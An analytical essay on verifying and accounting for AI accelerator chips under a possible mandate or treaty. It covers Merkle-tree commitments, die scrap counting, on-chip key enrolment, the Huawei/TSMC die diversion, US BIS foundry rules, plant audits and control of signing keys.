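Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic commitment to its list of chip identifiers. This is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the entries but would no longer match the list if anyone changed one. Cankaya hasn't seen the list but infers that TSMC has one, since a foundry would have great trouble finding faults in its process without knowing which dies it had made.

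The fingerprint comes from a structure called a Merkle tree. Suppose a plant has made four chips, A, B, C and D.

1. The plant hashes the entry for each chip, which gives four hashes, a, b, c and d. With the common SHA-256 method, each hash is 32 bytes long.
2. It joins a and b end to end and hashes the result to get ab. It does the same with c and d to get cd.
3. It joins ab and cd and hashes them to get abcd, the root. The plant publishes only the root.

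If someone later changes one digit in the entry for C, c changes, so cd changes, and the root no longer matches the published one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that gives the same hash.

The tree also lets the plant prove that one chip is in the record without showing the others. To prove that C is there, the plant gives the inspector C's entry and two hashes, d and ab. The inspector hashes the entry to get c, combines that with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the published root.

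Each further level doubles the number of chips the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. For a tree of n chips, the proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A tree of 20 million chips needs 25 levels, because 24 levels can hold only about 16.8 million chips (2²⁴) and 25 can hold about 33.6 million. The proof therefore needs about 25 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 800 bytes.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies a similar system that logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Before hashing, the system puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each joined pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. Cankaya notes that such logs have recorded over 2.5 billion certificates since 2013, so a tree of 20 million chips would be small by comparison.

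The record has to grow as the plant makes more chips. Suppose the plant adds E, F, G and H, whose entries combine into efgh. The new root is the hash of abcd joined to efgh. The plant reveals efgh, and anyone who kept the old root, abcd, can join it to efgh, hash the result and check that the hash matches the new root. If it does, the plant has added entries without altering the first four. For 20 million chips, this check needs at most 26 hashes, one more than the proof that a chip is in the record.

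One practical weakness is that a dishonest plant could keep two records and give one root to the US government and another to the Chinese government. Laurie and colleagues warn that their logs are vulnerable to this and need either trust or further protection. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, has outside parties check a log, add their signatures and, if they wish, keep a copy. For chips, several governments could each store every root and compare them.

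The other weakness is that chip identifiers are easy to guess. Valapu and colleagues recommend storing a hash of each identifier so that only someone holding the chip can work out the original. This works if the identifier is a long random number, but the Texas Instruments address has only 46 bits, or about 70 trillion possible values, and a fast graphics card can hash all of them in hours. A proof for chip C includes d, the hash of its neighbour's entry, so an inspector could guess details of chips they had no right to see and check the guesses against the hash. The plant can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

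Neither fix helps with a chip that the plant never entered. Inspectors who find such a chip can detect the violation, because the plant can't prove that the chip is in the record. But the root doesn't show that the chip exists, so inspectors may never find it. The fixes don't catch false entries either. If the plant lists a working die as destroyed, the proof for that entry will still check out.

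Cankaya calls this objection "somewhat contrived" in a footnote, because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and to pressure TSMC without a whistleblower noticing. This is a fair answer for chips that TSMC has already made, and a good reason to publish a commitment to those soon. But it is weak for chips made under a future treaty, when everyone would know how valuable an unlisted accelerator was.

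### Counting the dies that fail

To find chips missing from the record, inspectors have to compare what went into the plant with what came out. Suppose a fab processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, the yield is 70%, and each accelerator uses two dies. The table compares an honest report with one that understates the yield by one percentage point.

| | Honest report | Yield understated by one point |
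|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dies | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Dies that pass | 42,000 | 41,400 |
| Dies that fail | 18,000 | 18,600 |
| Packages, before packaging losses | 21,000 | 20,700 |

The false report hides 600 good dies, enough for 300 accelerators, or about 1.4% of the batch. At that rate, a plant producing 20 million accelerators would hide about 286,000, more than enough for a very large secret data centre.

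An inspector who sees only the number of packages has little chance of noticing a one-percentage-point lie about yield, because only the plant knows its true average. Yield also drifts as machines age and engineers adjust the process, so 69% looks no more suspicious than 70%. An inspector who knew the true average should be able to spot the lie if defects struck each die independently, because chance would then typically move the yield of 60,000 dies by only about 0.2 points.

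Tracking the failed dies is therefore as important as tracking the good ones. The record should give an outcome for all 60,000 positions, such as packaged, destroyed or kept for analysis, and inspectors should be able to check the rejects before anyone destroys them. If someone has already taken the 600 good dies, the reject bin will contain 18,000 dies instead of 18,600. If the good dies are still there, about 3% of the supposed rejects will work, and an inspector who retests 100 of them at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one good die.

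For this to work, the tester has to number failed dies too, if their fuses still work. Otherwise a plant could fill the bin with rejects from another product. Dies too damaged to be numbered need a physical count while they are still on the wafer.

Genuine rejects can also be valuable. Some counterfeits are chips that failed production tests and were then salvaged and repackaged as good ones, according to Microwave Journal. AI dies are particularly suitable for this because they contain many copies of the same circuit. A die with a few dead cores may fail the test for NVIDIA's best product and still train a model quite well. The record should use "failed" to mean only that a die missed a particular specification, and the plant should account for each failed die until it is destroyed.

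Companies can lie in the same way at other steps. A fab that leaves ten wafers out of the record hides 600 dies, 420 of them working, without changing its reported yield of 70%. To catch this, inspectors have to compare recorded wafer starts with deliveries of blank wafers and with the logs of the machines that process them. A packager that exaggerates its losses by one percentage point hides 210 finished accelerators, so broken packages need the same treatment as failed dies.

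Memory makers' records provide a check from outside the fab. If each accelerator has eight HBM stacks, the 300 hidden ones need 2,400 stacks with serial numbers that SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron has on file. The packager would have to explain where those stacks went. It could claim that they arrived faulty, but the supplier might ask for them back. It could claim to have ruined them during packaging, but then it should also have 600 ruined logic dies to show. A cheat who controls only the foundry's records would find it hard to account for the missing stacks, though one who also controlled the memory maker's records could.

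Some packagers already count scrap this carefully for smart-card chips. *Site Security Target for ASE ChungLi Lite* (Hsu, 2023) describes a "Zero-Balance" rule at one of ASE's plants in Taiwan. The plant tracks good and defective devices individually until it ships or destroys them. At every handover, either an automated system checks the devices or two employees confirm the transfer.

The rule shows that a commercial plant can count its scrap device by device. But it protects clients from theft, and the plant's management wants it to work. If management were helping to hide dies, both employees at the handover would report to the people hiding them, so a treaty would need an outsider at some handovers. Hsu also notes that some clients ask the plant to return defective devices instead of destroying them. The record would have to follow those devices back to the client, or returning rejects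 would become the easiest way to divert dies without a record.

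## Putting a secret key in each chip

Counterfeiters can copy a chip's number, so a remote inspector needs the chip to prove its identity with a secret key. This works only if nobody at the factory kept a copy of the key, which depends largely on where the key came from.

### Three ways to create a key

The simplest method is injection, in which a machine outside the chip generates a random key and the tester burns it into the chip's fuses. The machine is usually a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that stores keys and signs with them. NVIDIA offers injection to companies that build products around Jetson, its line of small computers for robots and similar devices. NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning* explains that a factory floor may not be very secure, so the HSM encrypts the fuse data to keep anyone who taps the cable to the chip from learning anything useful.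 The chip then decrypts the data with a key in its permanent memory.

Encryption doesn't stop whoever runs the HSM from keeping a copy of the key, which is why Flashbots rejects injection altogether. Encryption also creates more secrets to protect. Each Jetson chip holds 64 decryption keys, according to NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning*. They are stored in read-only memory, which is normally identical in every chip of a model, so a thief who got one could decrypt any intercepted data that relied on it. A dishonest plant could also inject the same key into two chips, and a remote inspector could not tell them apart.

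A chip can instead make its own key. A true random number generator turns electrical noise into random bits, and fuses store the result. The tester starts the process and waits for a signal that the number is ready, so it never needs to see the key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, a security processor in the company's consumer devices.

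With this method, no HSM operator has a list of secrets. But an insider could read the fuses before the plant closes the chip's test port, or the designer could rig the generator to produce predictable numbers. A faulty generator might also give many chips the same key. Flashbots points out that testers can sample the generator's output to check that it looks random. The certificate authority should reject any public key it has seen before, which would also catch some deliberate copies.

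A chip with a physically unclonable function (PUF) doesn't have to store its key. No fab can make two transistors exactly alike, and a PUF is a circuit that turns the small differences into a number unique to the chip. The chip recreates its key from that number at every start-up, so an attacker has no key fuses to photograph. Bellemare says that probing most PUFs should also destroy the pattern that produces the key. PUFs are already common in small connected devices, and Microchip's *Embedded Characteristics* lists one with 256 bits of key randomness and a built-in self-test.

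The drawback is that heat and voltage change some of the readings. A key has to be exactly right every time, so the chip needs to correct these errors. Suppose five cells of the circuit read 10110 in the factory, and the chip has to store a secret bit, 1. It repeats the bit five times to get 11111, then records 01001, where each 1 marks a position at which 11111 differs from the reading. This record can sit in ordinary memory, because it doesn't reveal the bit to anyone who lacks the reading. Later, when the chip is hot, the cells read 10010. Flipping the two positions marked in the record gives 11011, and the chip recovers the secret bit by taking the majority, which is still 1.

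Five cells per bit would not be enough in practice. If each cell had a 10% chance of being misread, a 256-bit key would be wrong at nearly 90% of start-ups. With 25 cells per bit, it would be wrong at about one start-up in 24,000, which is still about four failures each time a data centre restarts 100,000 accelerators. Real designs use more efficient codes, but someone has to test them across the full range of temperatures and voltages, and inspectors need a rule for chips whose keys fail.

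For an accelerator, the best default is probably a key that the chip generates and stores in fuses. This leaves no list of secrets to steal and avoids the reliability problem of a PUF. Its main weakness is that an attacker who opens the package may be able to read the fuses with the right microscope. Flashbots would combine a generated key with one from a PUF, so that an attacker has to obtain both.

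*Caliptra*, the CHIPS Alliance's specification for the open-source security block, allows a cheaper combination in which the chip mixes its own random number with one from the factory. If the mixing is sound, the result stays secret as long as either number does. That would suit a treaty whose members trust different companies.

### Enrolling the chip

Once a chip has a key, the certificate authority has to vouch for it. CHIPS Alliance sets out the order for a chip that contains Caliptra:

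1. The chip starts as a "brick" that does almost nothing. The tester unlocks it with a password-like token, tests its circuits and burns in the tokens that control later stages.
2. The tester moves the chip into its manufacturing state and burns a 64-byte secret seed into the fuses.
3. The chip computes its private and public keys from the seed. It puts the public key in a certificate signing request, which the tester reads out.
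4. An HSM on an isolated network checks the request and signs the certificate.
5. The tester can store the certificate in the product's permanent memory.
6. The tester moves the chip into its production state, which closes debug access, the route engineers use to see and control the inside of a chip.

Fuses record each state, so the chip can move forward but never back. After the last step, an engineer needs an authorised digital signature to reopen debug access.

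The process is most vulnerable when the request travels from the chip to the HSM. In Caliptra's first version, someone who controlled that link could replace the chip's request with their own, and the HSM would certify their key, which might be stored on a laptop instead of in the chip. The second version adds to the request a code that proves it came from the chip. The HSM needs a matching secret to check the code, so the plant has to guard that secret too.

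The plant needs a hardware security module (HSM) however the key is created. For injection, the HSM must generate device keys and deliver them safely. With on-chip generation or a physical unclonable function (PUF), the HSM doesn't have to do this, but the plant still needs one to sign certificates. A PUF also needs somewhere to store its error-correction data.

CHIPS Alliance gives no test times, but tester time is unlikely to be the main expense. Even if enrolment took ten seconds, over ten times as long as programming the PlayStation 3's fuses, seven testers running continuously could enrol 20 million accelerators in a year. The HSMs, the isolated networks and the staff to run them would probably cost more than the tester time, especially if every test company needed its own.

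### What NVIDIA discloses

NVIDIA's public documents explain how to check a GPU's identity much better than how the GPU got it. NVIDIA says that each H100 has a unique private key in its fuses, and that the company keeps the public key to make the device certificate. This is consistent with either injecting the key or generating it on the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also describes a key fused onto the GPU, for both Hopper (the H100's generation) and its successor, Blackwell.

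NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* goes further for the switches in GB200 systems, stating that the identity key of each component that signs reports is available only to that component. The same assurance for GPUs would be useful, but a rival government would want to know how the factory ensured this. A mandate should at least require the designer to disclose where the key comes from and which machines handle it, which would cost almost nothing.

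The H100 signs its reports with a separate attestation key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) found that the chip derives this key at start-up by combining a secret burned into its fuses with fingerprints of its firmware, so changing the measured firmware changes the key.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists several results beyond the basic checks on certificates, signatures and firmware. These include whether the certificate and the report refer to the same firmware, whether secure boot is on and whether debug facilities are enabled. A mandate would have to specify which of these results a chip needs in order to pass.

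Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the GPU disables debug access through its JTAG test port in confidential mode, which protects a customer's data from the cloud operator. But the host computer can turn this mode off, and the owner, who may be trying to fool an inspector, controls the host. The mandate should therefore require attestation and closed debug access in every mode that can run AI workloads.

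Genuine chips can fail these checks too. When a channel in a Hopper GPU's memory goes bad, a diagnostic tool can blow fuses to switch off the channel and keep the GPU working. NVIDIA warns that this repair changes the GPU's fingerprints, so the repaired GPU may fail the checks with drivers older than r550.127.05.

Customers who use another company's verifier still depend on NVIDIA. Intel's attestation service checks the processor's evidence but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. Customers can also check a GPU on their own machines, although NVIDIA warns that local information about revoked certificates may be out of date.

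### What Caliptra adds

Caliptra is much easier for outsiders to examine, because anyone can read its circuit design and firmware. NCC Group (2023) assessed its security for Microsoft. Caliptra also encrypts the seed in the fuses with a key built into the hardware, so an attacker who reads the fuses still has to decrypt the seed.

But Caliptra's open specification leaves physical countermeasures, the foundry's integration work and the security of the manufacturing process to the companies involved. Two plants could build the same design and protect its seeds very differently, so a government can't approve a chip just because it contains Caliptra.

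Caliptra gives buyers some protection against a careless or dishonest factory. The chip has two spare fuse slots of 16 bytes each. A buyer can have the chip fill one with fresh random bits, and the chip then derives a new key that nobody can compute from the old seed alone. CHIPS Alliance advises the buyer to register this key when the chip arrives and trust only this key afterwards.

Having the chip create a fresh key helps an honest buyer, but under a mandate the buyer may be the one cheating. A buyer who had obtained the chip's original seed could use it to vouch for a new key stored in ordinary software, and a remote inspector would accept that key. To rely on a fresh key, an inspector would have to be with the chip when it creates the key.

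A chip may also leave the plant without a certificate. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, describe three arrangements:

- A company that makes chips for its own use controls the whole process.
- A supplier that builds chips for one customer installs the seeds and ships the chips, and the customer signs the certificates on arrival.
- A supplier that sells on the open market signs the certificates before shipping.

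The second arrangement makes commercial sense, because the customer may not want to rely on the supplier's signature. But it would leave the packager with no certificate to check. A mandate could let the customer add its own certificate later, but it should still require each chip to have a certificate that the scheme recognises before shipping.

### The gap between wafer test and packaging

A plant could enrol each die at wafer test, before it is packaged as part of an accelerator, rather than do all of this at final test. After wafer test, the die may travel a long way to the packager, sometimes across the Pacific.

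Early enrolment keeps the secrets at the fab and lets the packager confirm that each die is the one the fab sent. But it also means the authority certifies dies that may never become accelerators. In the earlier example, a packager hid 210 accelerators by falsely claiming to have ruined 1% of its packages. With early enrolment, those accelerators would contain certified dies and could pass as genuine until someone revoked the certificates.

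Enrolling chips at final test avoids this, because the certificate describes a finished product. But the dies travel without keys, and an insider could swap a die for another with the same number. Every company that does final testing would also need access to the certificate authority.

I would expect a split to work best, and Caliptra's designers have already allowed for one. Trippel and colleagues include the option of collecting signing requests in a secure database and signing them later. A mandate could use it like this:

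1. At wafer test, each die creates its key, and the fab records the public half.
2. At final test, the packager sends the die a random number and checks the signed reply against the fab's record, which would expose a swapped die.
3. The authority signs the certificate only when the package has passed its tests and the packager has recorded its dies and memory stacks.

If a package contains two logic dies, the certificate should cover both dies' keys. Otherwise a packager could pair a recorded die with an unrecorded one and get a certificate for the result.

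Even a well-timed certificate does little to stop theft, because a stolen die without one can still train models in a secret data centre. A lock would be more useful against theft. Open Se Cura describes disabling chips before they move between manufacturing stages, so that the next plant needs a token to unlock them. In Caliptra, the first unlocking token is part of the circuit design, so it is the same for every chip. Fuses hold the later tokens, so a plant can give each die its own.

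If the designer makes the computing cores depend on this lock, a thief who steals a die in transit also needs its token. The fab should therefore send the tokens separately, and only for dies that the packager has confirmed receiving.

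## Approving fabs and packagers to certify chips

Enrolment, scrap counts and unlocking tokens all depend on a plant's staff accurately recording what they did. A mandate therefore has to specify which plants may issue certification records, who checks them, and what happens when a plant's records are wrong. The United States has had a limited scheme of this kind since January 2025, in which approved packagers vouch for a few facts about advanced chips. It followed what is probably the largest known diversion of AI dies from a foundry.

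### The dies that reached Huawei

American export rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made the die in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered a very similar chip from TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any link with Huawei.

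There are two main estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained from TSMC. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now has all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted on SemiWiki, put the figure at about 2.9 million, from wafers that Huawei bought through Sophgo for about $500 million, or roughly $170 a die. The estimates don't conflict, because the officials gave only a minimum, and the best available estimate is between 2 and 3 million dies.

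Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, combines two of these dies, so the stock was enough for 1 to 1.5 million accelerators. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says this "die bank" kept Huawei supplied through 2024 and 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in 910C samples in October 2025, alongside older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

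TSMC could have signed an accurate certificate for every one of these dies, because it had made them on the wafers and with the process that its files would show. The deception was about who wanted the dies and what for, which a certificate of manufacture doesn't cover.

Certification records would still have helped investigators afterward. An identifier in its fuses would have let them trace the die TechInsights found to an order without comparing circuits. The records would also have given them an exact count of the dies, whereas the public still has two estimates that differ by up to 900,000.

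Preventing the diversion would have been much harder. If the law had required a governance feature in every accelerator, TSMC could have refused a design that lacked one, but only if it had recognised the design as an accelerator. Sophgo had a strong incentive to describe it as something else. Locking each die until it reached an approved packager would not have helped either, because the designer designs the lock and could have kept a way around it. A certificate issued at final test would have made no difference, since Huawei wanted loose dies and did not need them certified.

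The foundry therefore needs a rule for chips whose purpose it can't confirm. The US government decided to treat every advanced logic chip as an AI chip until someone it trusts shows otherwise.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The Commerce Department's BIS set out this approach in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The document describes Chinese companies using intermediaries and shell companies to get chips. It doesn't name Sophgo, but BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to its list of restricted buyers at about the same time.

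BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. This missed some chips that had fewer transistors but were still powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into a much more powerful product. Foundries couldn't always determine a chip's performance themselves, because contracts may forbid them to analyse a customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from that file anyway.

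The rule covers every logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one. A foundry or packager that wants to export such a chip, or transfer it within a foreign country, must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip. Chips fall into that category if their "total processing performance" is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area is high enough. This score is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores nearly 16,000.

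The company can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

1. An approved or authorised designer provides a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip is below the performance limits.
2. The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (a group that includes China), and attests that the finished package has fewer transistors than the threshold.
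3. An approved packager does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

The threshold depends on whether the package contains HBM and, from 2027, on the year.

| Year of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion |
| 2027 | below 30 billion | below 35 billion |
| 2028 | below 30 billion | no separate figure |
| 2029 onwards | below 30 billion | below 40 billion |

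The 2028 gap appears in the published text and looks like a drafting mistake. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, far above every figure in the table.

The packager estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results for all the dies in the package. If a process fits 90 million per square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as 27 billion transistors and passes, but a package with two such dies counts as 54 billion and fails. Counting the dies together closes the gap in the earlier guidance. Two packages on the same circuit board, each with one such die, would still both pass, even if the owner linked them.

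The packager attests only to the approximate transistor count and, where it matters, the absence of HBM. It can establish both from the size of the dies, the foundry's description of the process and its own parts list, and both are the same for every chip of that design. A packager certifying a governance feature would have to test each chip and vouch for a secret it can't see.

BIS approved 33 designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, and 24 packagers, including TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Samsung and Intel. BIS looked for packagers that already handled advanced logic chips and had headquarters outside Macau and the embargoed countries, then vetted them using open sources and other information available to the government. It mentions no plant audits. Foundries don't need approval to use the second route, although several are on the list of approved packagers.

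A company that wants to join either list must tell BIS its addresses, who owns it, any ties it has to governments or armed forces, which advanced chips it expects to handle and how it keeps records. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A committee from several agencies considers the company's record on export controls, its ability to prevent diversion, whether it needs an inspection before approval, and its home country's export controls. The company must report any material change afterwards, and BIS can revise, suspend or revoke all or part of its status.

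The consent to inspections is probably the most useful part for a wider mandate. American officials have no right to inspect a packaging plant in Taiwan or South Korea, but a plant that wants the business can agree to inspections.

**What foundries report.** Each quarter, foundries tell BIS which controlled or presumptively controlled chips they sold to authorised designers, with product names and quantities. An authorised designer is one that BIS hasn't approved but that is headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries and has no parent company in an embargoed country. Foundries also complete a questionnaire on each designer, covering whether the company lacks a website, whether its phone number has another country's code, and whether it is ordering more than a company of its size should need. An unexplained "yes" requires further investigation.

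The foundries don't have to report chips made for approved designers, so their reports leave out nearly all the world's accelerators and would be little help in counting chips for a treaty.

The rule would very probably have stopped the Sophgo order. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorised, and loose dies sent to China would not have qualified for either packaging route, so TSMC would have needed a licence. A better-disguised front company would have had a reasonable chance of getting around the rule. If it had set up in Taiwan and hidden its owners, it could have become an authorised designer and vouched for its own chip. The only remaining obstacle would have been the questionnaire, whose question about size ought to have flagged a $500 million order.

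### How the rule has changed

BIS meant the authorised category to be temporary. A designer originally had to apply for full approval by 13 April 2026 to keep its status, and would then have kept it for only 180 days. Days before the deadline, BIS moved it to 31 December 2026. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) says the change gives companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications, and estimates that it will add 20 approved designers. A designer that applies on the last day could remain authorised until the end of June 2027, almost two and a half years after the rule took effect.

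Some members of Congress thought the government was doing too little with the rule. One House member called on the government to enforce it (Tom's Hardware, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*). In June 2026, a Republican and a Democratic senator urged the government to stop foundries such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026).

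BIS tightened the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Most of the new rule concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption. That change depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

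The South Korean trade newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that attestations from foundries and approved packagers no longer count if the designer or its parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which leaves only the designer route. The aim is to stop Chinese-owned front companies in South-East Asia from dividing an AI chip into pieces that each fall below the transistor threshold. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, and 이 expects them to suffer, because smaller designers without approval were the main users of the packager route.

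BIS stopped accepting approved packagers' transistor counts for certain customers, although there is no public sign that any approved packager lied. BIS mainly wanted to know whether those customers were building AI hardware for China, and even an accurate transistor count couldn't show that.

Within days of the change, TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, which could affect chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are more than ten years old, and many ordinary products use them. A presumption that covers every chip made on these processes will catch many harmless ones, so it needs a quick and reliable way to release them.

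BIS already requires more than a company's own assurance when the stakes are higher. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows case-by-case licences for exporting chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China, and one condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips first.

### Two schemes that accredit plants

BIS approves companies largely on their reputation, whereas two older schemes examine how suppliers operate. The US Defense Department's trusted supplier programme accredits companies that make custom chips for military systems, and the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, accredits sites that install secret keys in SIM chips.

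| | Defense Department | GSMA |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Design, masks, fabrication, packaging, testing and brokers | Production sites that handle SIM keys and customer data |
| Who checks | A Defense Department agency, the Defense Microelectronics Activity | Specialist auditors working to the GSMA's published standard |
| Size | Roughly 80 suppliers, nearly all in the United States | Several dozen sites around the world |
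| Main known failure | Years without a leading-edge fab | Reported theft of keys from the largest SIM maker |

The military programme began in 2004 with IBM's fabs. Suppliers must show that they can track chips at every step and protect them from tampering, substitution and copying. No sabotage at an accredited plant has been widely reported, although a well-hidden Trojan might never be found. The programme's trouble was commercial, because the Pentagon buys too few chips to persuade a company to run a leading-edge fab for its sake. In 2015 IBM handed its chip business to GlobalFoundries, which is mainly owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes. The Pentagon has since looked for ways to use commercial plants that lack accreditation.

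An accelerator mandate would give regulators much more bargaining power. Accelerators take up most of the world's advanced packaging capacity, so a packager that refused an audit would lose its best customers. Requiring American staff or ownership would give up that advantage, because the plants that matter are in Taiwan and South Korea.

The GSMA's scheme is a closer model, because SIM makers install a secret key in every chip, and they make billions of them. The scheme accredits individual sites, and each certificate expires unless the site passes another audit. A new site first gets a provisional certificate, and auditors return once it is in live production.

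Its best-known failure happened outside the audited rooms. In 2015 The Intercept reported, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence agencies had broken into the network of Gemalto, then the largest SIM maker, and collected keys on their way to mobile operators. Gemalto concluded that it had probably been attacked in 2010 and 2011, but that the attack had reached only office networks and could not have led to a massive theft of keys. In either account, the weak point was that SIM makers had to send operators a copy of every key. If an accelerator generates its own key, the plant has no copy to send. The audit should still cover everywhere that seeds, tokens and signing requests travel, including the office network.

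### What a certified plant should have to do

A mandate could require consent to inspections, as BIS does, and site audits, as the GSMA does. The regulator should approve each plant separately, since two plants with the same owner can have very different locks, managers and staff. BIS, by contrast, lists ASE's holding company rather than its individual plants.

The standard could build on Common Criteria, an international system for certifying secure products and the sites that make them. ASE described its "Zero-Balance" scrap rule in a document written for that system. An accelerator standard could add the checks on wafers, rejected dies, memory stacks and key enrolment. Auditors should watch a real production run from start to finish, then pick finished chips and trace them backwards through the records, because a plant can prepare a demonstration more easily than its whole archive.

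The plant should pay for the audit but not choose the auditor. If plants can choose, strict auditors will lose work to lenient ones. The body running the scheme should collect the fees, assign the auditors and move them between plants every few years. Governments that distrust each other could each send an auditor, or each have the right to reject a proposed one.

A plant should assign at least three jobs to separate groups: running the testers, controlling the hardware security module that signs certificates, and comparing the number of certificates with the number of dies and packages. The group doing the comparison should report to someone outside the plant's management who has no production target.

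Auditors also need to test some of the output between visits. If 1% of a plant's chips lack the feature, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% lack it, the sample has to be about 3,000 to have the same chance. The sample doesn't need to grow with the plant's output, so 3,000 chips a year would be enough even for a plant that makes 20 million accelerators. But the auditors have to choose the sample themselves, from everything that is ready to ship.

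Reporting should be more frequent and more complete than under the BIS rule. A quarterly report would ideally cover every customer, approved or not, and give totals for wafers started, dies passed, dies destroyed, packages finished and certificates issued. The plant should report some events within a day or two, such as a missing HSM, a batch of duplicate keys or a count that doesn't balance. It will do so more readily if it only has to fix the problems it reports but faces suspension for hiding them.

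Suspension is the hardest part to make credible. Given TSMC's dominance, no government is likely to shut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips over a bookkeeping failure, and TSMC knows this. The scheme therefore needs smaller penalties, such as suspending one production line or one product, or letting the plant keep working but holding its finished chips in a guarded warehouse until outside inspectors have tested them. Holding back a month's accelerators would cost the plant and its customers a great deal of money, but the customers would eventually get their chips.

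The scheme also needs a rule for chips that the plant certified before anyone noticed the problem. If a plant makes 20 million accelerators a year and auditors come once a year, a failed audit could cast doubt on all 20 million. Quarterly audits would reduce that to about 5 million. Each certification record should name the production line, tester and HSM used, so that inspectors can recall the few thousand chips that went through a faulty machine and leave the rest in service.

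## Deciding who holds the signing keys and the records

A plant can pass its audit and run the signing machine every day without controlling the key inside it. A mandate has to specify who controls that key, and who may approve firmware, withdraw a certificate or look up a customer in the production records. Foreign governments will probably care more about who has these powers than about the chip's design, because a well-designed chip is no use to them if a rival can sign anything.

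### What each power allows

There are five powers to assign. A holder can do harm with each one by misusing it or by refusing to use it.

| Power | If the holder misuses it | If the holder refuses to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing chip certificates | Software on an ordinary server passes as a genuine chip | New chips from a disfavoured plant never pass a check |
| Signing firmware | Every chip of a model accepts code that hides activity, leaks data or stops work | Known flaws stay open |
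| Revoking certificates | Genuine chips fail their checks | Chips with stolen keys keep passing |
| Reading certification records | Competitors or spies learn who bought what | Inspectors can't tell whether any chips are missing |
| Correcting records | Diverted chips disappear from the list | Honest mistakes look like smuggling |

Suppose a data-centre owner has secretly sold 2,400 accelerators. With a false certificate for each one, tying the missing chip's number to a key on an ordinary server, the owner could use that server to answer inspectors in the chips' place. A certificate authority might sell the owner these certificates, or its government might order it to issue them and make it a crime to tell anyone. Hackers might also obtain them without the authority's knowledge, because anyone who controls the requests sent to its hardware security module (HSM) can get certificates signed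 without extracting the signing key.

Firmware signing is the most dangerous of the five powers. A single signed update can go to millions of chips, whereas a false certificate misleads inspectors about only one. The signer usually also publishes the list of approved firmware fingerprints, so a malicious version would look normal in an attestation report.

### Four possible holders

**The chip designer** usually holds the keys today. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on a security feature of AMD's server processors, explains that AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules (HSMs) and uses it only to sign a key for each processor family. It then uses the family key to sign a certificate for each chip. Designers write the firmware, so they can fix a flaw quickly, and they would lose customers if they were careless with their keys.

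But a designer that revokes certificates is declaring its own products untrustworthy, often ones its best customers are using. It also has to obey its own government. A Chinese inspector has little reason to believe that NVIDIA would refuse a secret order from the US government, and an American inspector would have the same doubt about Huawei and the Chinese government.

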